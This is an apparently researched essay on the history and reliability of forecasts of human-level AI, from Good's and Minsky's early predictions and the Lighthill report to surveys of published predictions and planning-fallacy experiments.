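All these periods ended without such a machine, if a generation is about thirty years and "our lifetime" means Minsky's. He wrote the phrase at 33 and died in 2016.

Good's 1959 forecast has the same form as the formula P(possible) × F(t). He thought it "odds on" that people would build the machine within a hundred years. If they did, he guessed it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. So he separated whether it would be built from when, but his range for when was far too narrow. It left hardly any chance that the machine would arrive between 30 and 100 years later, although he had just allowed a century for it. He did not explain why he chose 20.

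By 1962 Good had an argument for his forecast. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a baby would then follow at many times the expense, and one like the baby Newton for only a little more. Good estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or between $50 million and $5 billion. The argument resembles Moravec's and may well help identify which steps are hard. But it doesn't indicate when the lizard-level machine would be built, and the whole forecast depended on that.

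Good did at least revise his forecast. Between 1962 and 1970 he moved the date from 1978 to 1994, or two years for each year that passed. His target had also changed slightly, but he had clearly learned from the delay.

Minsky's 1967 forecast, another example of the first-step fallacy, follows directly from a list of what programs could already do. "Today we have the beginnings," he wrote, and named machines that played games, learned to play them, solved abstract mathematical problems and handled ordinary language.

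### "How long do we have to wait?"

At a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, two prominent AI researchers, McCarthy and Minsky, tried to change the mind of an outsider, John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, who had given a lecture on the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the computers of the time. Minsky added that the IBM 704 could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, although he doubted it. He also said he would bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than people.

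Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..." He was pointing out that the bets had no dates, not denying that Minsky might be right.

Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, made a similar point more carefully. If the brain is a machine, he said, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But one machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another, and somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. This is a fair description of today's neural networks, though they run on digital chips.

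Two years later Shannon predicted remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to guide a search. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets in that time unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough, and he thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". Although he was cautious about AI, he warned that technical prophecies in general are usually too conservative, because people extend a straight line when growth is exponential.

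The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider took a similar view in his widely read 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He wanted computers to do the routine work of thinking while people set the goals and judged the results. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote. His programme was worthwhile across that whole range, so he did not need to guess when machines would be able to do the thinking without people.

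### Samuel's list for 1984

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote one of the first programs that learned to play checkers, published two papers with predictions for 1984 a few years after Dartmouth. He reviewed those predictions in about 1981.

He had predicted developments in hardware and business well. Computers had become much smaller, cheaper and roughly a thousand times faster, and banks and airlines could not run without them. His predictions about AI and daily life had mostly failed. He had expected every computer's operating system to include a learning mechanism, and people to program by saying what they wanted and answering the computer's questions. He had also expected computers to translate telephone calls and beat the world champions at checkers, chess and Go. He thought people would watch any film ever made through a terminal at home, and libraries would survive only as museums.

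Much of this list is now ordinary life, so it is a good place to look for the possibility inference. The best evidence of it is Samuel's regret that nobody had asked him about the year 2000. He would probably have made about the same predictions, he said, and more of them might then have come true. If his list would have been the same for 1984 and 2000, he had written down what seemed possible and attached the year he was given, without working out how long each item would take.

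He offered other explanations too. He had deliberately thought in exponential terms and now feared he had overdone it. He had forgotten that AI also depended on terminals, data networks and programming languages, all of which improved more slowly than the computers themselves. He also admitted that he had made the predictions as advanced as he could because he wanted people to notice the computer, and he reminded his readers that he was working for IBM.

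### Other reasons for early dates

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought they would reach "the core of human intellectual behavior" if they understood great chess. Anyone who believed this could treat a predicted date for chess as a predicted date for almost everything else. Deep Blue won in 1997 but could do little except play chess. The mistake was about how much one success would prove, and even someone who estimated dates carefully could have made it.

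The early results also came quickly. The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006) quotes Solomonoff, who had returned for the anniversary, as saying of the Logic Theorist, "It felt like it was magic". The program did things that people had thought only humans could do, on a machine that was feeble even by the standards of the next decade. Measured from zero, progress would have looked very fast. This evidence made it reasonable to expect earlier dates, but not to assume that progress would continue at the same rate.

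Researchers also needed money. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that in the days when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". His admission fits with Samuel's, but it is hard to say how much the need for money explains particular forecasts. Simon was speaking at a banquet, and Good's reports do not read like grant requests. The need for money better explains why nobody in the field hurried to correct the optimists.

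### The prediction Minsky denied

Muehlhauser concluded that the early optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. Most early AI publications contain no forecast of how quickly the field would advance. People who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the surviving predictions probably come disproportionately from optimists. In a 1972 survey, computer scientists gave a median estimate of fifty years to human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* describes this as longer than the estimates in almost all surveys since.

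The most extreme prediction appeared in Life magazine in November 1970. In an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this wishful and said it would take 15 years.

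Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a rebuttal at the time, according to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, Shakey, and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described demonstrations that never took place, since the laboratory was changing computer systems during the visit. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could wander the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

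Minsky later said that at the time he had really agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find him saying so before 1981, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Minsky's 1967 estimate of a generation. Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. Still, the Life quotation is not good evidence of what he believed, because the reporter was unreliable. The same reporter is the source for the unnamed colleagues' estimate of "15 years".

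### Dreyfus and the translators

The librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first book-length attacks on AI in 1961. He argued that machine intelligence is impossible because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. If he was right, more time would not help. Muehlhauser found the argument unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the theorem would stop a machine but not a brain. Taube also thought that translation needed intuition, which computers could not have. Neural networks later translated well, although no one had settled whether they had intuition.

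The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who rejected talk of first steps, had a better case. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. He attributed the pattern to differences between people and programs. A chess player stays vaguely aware of the whole board and notices where something interesting is happening, while a program has to go through the possibilities one at a time. A listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means, without consulting a list of rules. A person sees what is essential in a problem before starting to solve it. Dreyfus thought more rules and more search would not give programs these abilities.

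Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers who had dismissed Dreyfus. After reading Dreyfus's report, he decided that its criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He found that researchers had rarely replied to it and had often misrepresented it when they did. He admitted that he couldn't know how it would have struck him without fifty years of hindsight.

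Dreyfus often described tasks as impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser argues that Dreyfus meant a computer programmed in the style of the day, with explicit rules for manipulating symbols. That narrower claim has held up well, but the literal one has not, because today's language models run on digital computers and use context to interpret ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus's careless wording encouraged readers to conclude that because one method had failed, all methods would.

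A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences was more precise in 1966. It reviewed machine translation and found that no computer had translated general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". This was a claim about time, and it was correct. Three years earlier, Shannon had similarly said that first-rate translation would require the computer to have some primitive notion of meaning, which might take some time and significant innovation. After the committee's report, the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Since only research could improve the prospects for machine translation, the committee's finding was a good reason to stop paying for translation systems but not to stop funding research.

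### Lighthill's two months

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outside opinion. Lighthill described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and conversation. Agar (2020) worked through Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?* and found that he charged for 39 days, at £12.60 a day, and that the council had steered him beforehand. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Bushell (2025) explains in *Brain boxes* that the research groups at Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers, and that the council seems to have worried about the cost.

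Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as recognising printed letters or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable progress, though much less than researchers had hoped. Category B was "Building Robots", by which he meant machines or programs that imitate human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing anything useful. Category B was meant to connect the other two and so make AI a single subject. He thought it was failing to do this, so he doubted that AI was a single subject.

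Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a program that looks four moves ahead, counting both sides, must consider 30^4, or 810,000, continuations. Looking eight moves ahead means considering about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further, because two more moves multiply the number of continuations by 900. This is why Lighthill wrote that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

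The known remedy was to give the program human knowledge about which possibilities were worth trying. He saw this as a setback for the more extreme versions of AI, because the intelligence then came from the programmers. It also meant that programs worked only in the narrow areas where someone had supplied that knowledge. He concluded that a program able to solve problems over a wide field "seems as remote as ever".

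Lighthill was right about the timing. He reported that people who had studied the work broadly agreed it was unrealistic to expect, in the 20th century, highly general systems that learned from a large store of knowledge, and none appeared. The optimists he was answering had learned little from their earlier failed predictions. In 1972, "able and respected scientists" wrote to him of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and of machines cleverer than people by 2000.

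He was less reliable on particular problems. He wrote that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach", yet by the 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten amounts on cheques. He suggested that software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself. He also expected AI to split into separate specialities within 25 years, because experience showed that only specialised programs worked. That was a fair summary of the programs of 1972, but in several of the areas he had used as examples, neural networks later did best with a general method and far less hand-coded knowledge.

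In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017) lists the speakers as Lighthill, McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh work. The proposition was that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Lighthill did not use the word "mirage" in his report, though people often attribute it to the report. It is a stronger claim than "as remote as ever", because it implies that such a robot is impossible rather than far off.

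### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy thought that Lighthill had left out AI's main purpose, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether or not the results are useful and whether or not brains work the same way. Looking ahead in chess, for instance, seems to be necessary for any player, "made of neurons or transistors". In McCarthy's view, none of Lighthill's three categories covered such work, so Lighthill had judged most of it by standards meant for other kinds of work.

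McCarthy answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. The Dartmouth proposal confirms this by noting that trying all possible answers in order was inefficient. At the workshop, McCarthy had invented a partial remedy for chess, now called alpha-beta pruning. The program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already found. In the best case, this lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. McCarthy suggested it to the IBM programmer Alex Bernstein, who was not convinced.

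This defence is true, but it makes the early optimism harder to excuse, because researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion and still underestimated it. McCarthy admitted as much when he regretted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general methods for controlling it in theorem proving.

McCarthy was more successful on the details. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as a triumph of conventional engineering. McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a cleared runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would need AI. Driving in ordinary traffic would too, and he said AI techniques were "not nearly ready" for that. Lighthill had also attributed the skill of chess programs to the formula that scores a position, but experiments had shown that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered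 more.

McCarthy also complained that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining what they had learned about intelligence. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. It makes demonstrations look like progress toward a larger goal when nobody has asked whether they lead there. Overall, he thought AI had been "only moderately successful" and had probably advanced faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences.

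In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy wrote that abandoning AI would mean deciding that understanding intellectual mechanisms was "impossible or not worthwhile". He left out the possibility that a funder might think the work possible and worthwhile but too early. Lighthill sometimes argued this way. He wrote that the 1970s were "not the right decade" to begin work on computers that would teach pupils by conversing with them. McCarthy could have answered that research has to begin before its results are due, but he needed to argue for that separately, because it does not follow from the goal being possible.

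### After 1973

Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for better computers. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill and, in his response, coined the term "cognitive science" for the use of computers to understand the mind. Bushell recounts that money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an archived commentary, describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 research meeting led to new funding under the government's Alvey Programme.

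The decline in the United States was less uniform. Muehlhauser found that some historians date the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest, to about 1973, when the Defense Department's research agency cut its spending on AI. But Nils Nilsson called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's laboratory in 1974. A few years later the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had not developed into anything more.

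Research on neural networks had already suffered from the opposite inference, from "difficult" to "impossible". In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks could not do certain things. Funding for neural network research then dwindled to almost nothing, according to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The proofs were sound, but they did not apply to the many-layered networks behind AI's later advances. A funder in 1970 had good reason to expect a long wait for useful results, but the proofs did not show that the approach could not work.

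Researchers became wary of putting dates on long-range predictions. In one collection of published predictions, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. All three compared trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's computing power. In the early 1980s, there was new enthusiasm for expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. R1, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development. Spending on AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

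These were mostly forecasts about deploying machines that already worked, so the forecasters had better grounds for their predictions than Simon had. Some forecasters still promised too much, such as a system that would combine the knowledge of several medical specialists and outperform any doctor. Minsky and his fellow AI researcher Roger Schank objected that expert systems used twenty-year-old methods that had merely become affordable. By 1982, Fortune was warning its readers about the first-step fallacy by name.

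AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter", at a panel discussion in 1984, when business was booming. Drew McDermott, who had complained earlier about wishful names for programs, opened it by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were again too high and would end in disaster. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, was the largest promise of the period, but it ended in 1992 without producing them.

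## Counts of past predictions

The early predictions that people still quote are mostly the ones that failed badly, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters usually expected. Several researchers have tried to correct for this by collecting as many predictions of when human-level AI would arrive as they could find and looking for patterns.

The oldest figures come from a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie published the results, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Respondents estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read Michie's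 graph as showing nobody at five years, 1 at ten, 17 at 20, 19 at 50 and 25 beyond that. They label these numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head-counts.

The dates given by the first two groups had passed by 2022 without human-level AI, so more than half of the respondents predicted it too early. They were still much more cautious than I. J. Good. The answers are also coarse, and AI Impacts points out that someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

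The following year, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) covered nearer goals in more detail in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They described hypothetical AI products and asked experts for two dates for each, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version. This separated capability forecasts from deployment forecasts, which few later collections have done.

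### 95 dates

The best-known collection of AI predictions began as a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the dates.

Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if it had a 50% probability, and the median answer for a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. He had to guess the meaning of some phrases, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away.

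Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) returned to the data and reported a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100. But over a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. One popular explanation is that this is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during the forecaster's career.

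A cluster at 20 years is not a mistake in itself, because every good forecaster would have said 20 years if AI really had been that far away. Repeating the same forecast decade after decade is more suspicious, but it can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, should always give 20 years as the median wait. On that view, sixty years without success had a probability of one in eight, which is unlucky but not enough to refute the view.

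### Experts and everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that expert and non-expert forecasts were similar. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 (39%) of the 33 non-expert predictions.

The finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how the forecaster arrived at the date. "Expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries, which also included causal models and philosophical arguments. It seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement, and non-experts who relied on experts. The comparison therefore counted Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each as both an expert and a non-expert.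 It counted Brad Darrach, the Life journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual fields. The table shows his percentages alongside median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of the collection. AGI researchers are those who work directly on artificial general intelligence rather than on narrower problems.

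| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ, and the cluster is due in large part to AGI researchers and futurists. But the samples behind the median dates are small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. People who already expect AGI early also have more reason to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that working on AGI makes people expect it early.

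There is less evidence for the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone timed AI to the end of their own life, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

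The law originally concerned copying human minds into computers. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT, who found that the dates in public predictions of mind copying matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays. Nobody kept her data, but she may have been right about her sample, because mind copying would save a person from death much more directly than human-level AI would. A wish to live forever explains little about the dates people predict for human-level AI.

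### Old predictions and new ones

AI Impacts cut the 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. It also replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the latest year in which the forecaster implied that AI would probably not exist yet, and the earliest year in which it probably would. Someone who says only that there will be no AI by 2080 has given the first year but not the second. The medians were 2033 and 2037, a few years later than the 2030 that Armstrong's method produced.

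AI Impacts used these data to check whether forecasters had changed their habits. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looked ahead was only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 were spread in much the same way. However, forecasters made most of the predictions within twenty years of one another, so this is limited evidence that their habits stayed the same. All six predictions from before 1980 gave less than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. But the 63 people who answered the 1972 poll, a group about ten times as large, were not especially optimistic.

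Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012. Because the two sets looked alike, they concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors as earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three of the 1980 dates have passed, but only two of the 1990 dates and one of the 2000 dates. Half of the failed predictions are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore give shorter times than the whole set, even if forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the times in both sets look the same, later forecasters must have been giving shorter times than earlier ones.

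The larger difficulty is that few of the predictions had come due. Their median date is 2037, so about half are for dates more than a decade after December 2026. Most of the predictions are a record of what people expected and cannot yet be checked.

### Who publishes a date

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts belonged to three groups: 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had got to know one another in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the forecasts worked for MIRI, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the futurists. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with different contacts, such as machine learning researchers, might have found quite different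 forecasts. For comparison, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including answers to surveys.

Even a perfect search would find too many early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers want to print surprising and urgent claims. People also tend to enter a field because they are hopeful about it. Finally, collectors can overlook one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and an earlier version of the MIRI collection included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no".

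AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The AI researchers in Kruel's interviews gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers in the collection as a whole. Attendees at a 2009 AGI conference said 2040, compared with 2033 for AGI researchers in the collection. Across all the comparisons, AI Impacts put the difference at less than a decade, which is too small to explain why Simon was wrong about 1980 but is a large part of a 20-year forecast.

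A collection of predicted dates also leaves out people who think AI will never arrive. At the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary conference, the organisers asked participants when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the results obtained by Müller and Bostrom, 41% of 123 people said more than 50 years, another 41% said never, and only 7% said 25 years or less. Some of those who answered "never" may have made the opposite inference, that fifty years of disappointment showed AI to be impossible.

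### What a count would have to record

A forecaster could give an early date without making the possibility inference, perhaps because they trusted a general method, copied a colleague, or needed a grant. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the forecaster's reasons, and the MIRI collection includes few of them. Armstrong and Sotala put 62 of the 95 predictions under "expert authority", which meant roughly that the forecaster had offered no argument beyond somebody's expertise, so the possibility inference could account for many of those dates or for none.

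Many of the remaining forecasters expected AI to arrive once computers matched some measure of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this reasoning holds only if AI needs nothing but "grind", their word for effort and resources that people can be confident will reach the goal. Many of these forecasters never explained why AI would need no new insights. Their error resembles mistaking "possible" for "reasonably easy", but they did use evidence about hardware to estimate the timing.

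In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight. They took its age as a hint that it was probably not about to be solved. This was reasonable, but the problem's age could not show how much longer it would remain unsolved.

To detect whether forecasters mistake "possible" for "reasonably easy", a count of past predictions would have to include each forecaster's probability that people can build human-level AI at all and their probability that people will have built it by a given year. It would also have to include each forecaster's reason for the date, or note that they gave none, and include the answers of people who said "never" or "not by then".

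The most revealing evidence would be two forecasts from the same person, made before and after learning something that bears only on whether AI is possible. A forecaster who was already nearly sure that it is, and still moves the date from fifty years away to twenty, is mistaking "possible" for "reasonably easy". Such cases are hard to find in published predictions, because most real news, such as an impressive new program, is also evidence about how fast the field is moving.

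### Forecasts about other technologies

Researchers have scored large collections of forecasts about other subjects, most of which have come due. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly from the 1960s to the 1990s, about technology, the economy, population, energy and the environment. All were made at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team could establish the outcome of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 could happen between 1997 and 2003.

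Mullins found that forecasters were as likely to give too late a date for an event as too early a date, which is evidence against a strong general habit of expecting things too soon. But Mullins measured error as the number of years between the predicted date and the date of the event, so the comparison may leave out the most premature forecasts, those of events that have never happened. Many of the forecasts were also about quantities such as population, for which nobody needed to prove that anything was possible.

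An earlier study by the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), dealt only with technology. It tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Errors again went equally in both directions. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is close to McCarthy's distinction. An expert's confidence that a machine can do something deserves more weight than the date the expert attaches to it.

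Forecasters appear to have done worse on a famous list from 1967, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the research organisation the Hudson Institute named 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge the list. They rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate, including widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. Muehlhauser (2017) estimated that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95% of the forecasts to come true, because they gave chances of up to about 83% to a second list of "less likely" innovations and must have put the first list higher. He cautioned that many entries were vague and that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same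 list.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communications were right, a much higher share than in any other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Forecasters of human-level AI in the 1960s therefore did badly in a branch of technology where other forecasters did unusually well. Arthur Samuel, similarly, was right about hardware but wrong about AI. This may be because people could follow steady improvements in chips and networks from year to year, but had no similar way to track progress towards general intelligence.

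Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and people who predicted that things would stay as they were did about as well as people who predicted change.

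## Experiments on how people judge time and difficulty

It is rarely clear from a published prediction why the forecaster chose a date, but an experimenter can control what people know before they choose one. An experimenter could test the possibility inference directly by describing the same unsolved problem to two groups and telling only one of them that a solution certainly exists. Both groups would then estimate how long it would take to find a solution, assuming there is one. Being told that a solution exists would change P(possible) but not F(t), so if the group that was told gave shorter times, its members would be making the possibility inference.

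No experiment of this kind has turned up. The evidence below is indirect, and most of it comes from people judging everyday tasks.

### What people hear in "possible"

The closest experiments are about how people use and understand the words "will" and "can". In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how much certain products varied and asked them to write natural sentences about them using either word. When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people typically wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5, the top of the range, which few batteries reached. Yet people who read a statement containing "can" took the outcome to be probable.

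"Possible" causes the same confusion. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) summarises earlier studies in which speakers used the word for outcomes with a 5 to 10% chance, while listeners usually take it to mean about 50%. In one study, participants chose 45 cm as a "possible" sea-level rise from a chart that gave it a 10% chance, and later estimated its chance at 50%.

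However, the new experiments by Juanchich and colleagues suggest that particular words cause part of this effect. When 114 British adults could choose both an outcome and how to express its probability, only 15% of their usable statements named an extreme outcome. Most people chose the most common outcome, though they still overestimated how likely it was.

These findings could explain why readers take a cautious remark as an exciting forecast. A researcher who says that human-level AI is possible within ten years may mean that it has a one in twenty chance, and a reader may think the chance is one in two. Neither has inferred that human-level AI is easy to achieve from the fact that it is possible, and the experimenters did not ask participants how hard anything was to achieve. The findings also don't cover McCarthy's "ultimately possible", which gives no date for readers to misjudge.

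### Late theses and a one-hour tutorial

Psychologists know much more about how people estimate the time their own work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked Canadian students to predict when they would finish various tasks, then recorded when they did.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished within predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
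| Everyday academic work | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Everyday tasks outside university | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The average times leave out work that students had not finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the true delays were longer. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date. The students' predictions were more than hopes, since on average they felt 74% certain of finishing their everyday academic work on time.

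Even so, students who predicted longer times for their theses usually did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their predictions were a better guide to which theses would be slow than to how long each would take.

Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while making such predictions. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the project, 7% were about past projects (mostly ones that had gone well), and 3% were about what might go wrong. In terms of the obstacle model, these students were planning as if r were zero.

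The tutorial experiment tested whether reminding people of their past corrects their predictions. In it, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete about an hour's work on a computer, which recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they had usually finished similar assignments, and were told to keep this in mind. They remembered finishing about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were no later than the first group's.

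A third group had to connect those memories with the new assignment by working out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and writing a plausible story of how that could happen. Their average prediction rose to 7.0 days, within about a tenth of a day of the average time they took. The exercise removed the bias, but the typical error was still about two days, as in the other groups, because the third group now overestimated about as often as it underestimated. If the students had relied only on their memories, they would have been far too pessimistic, since they finished this assignment much earlier than they remembered finishing others.

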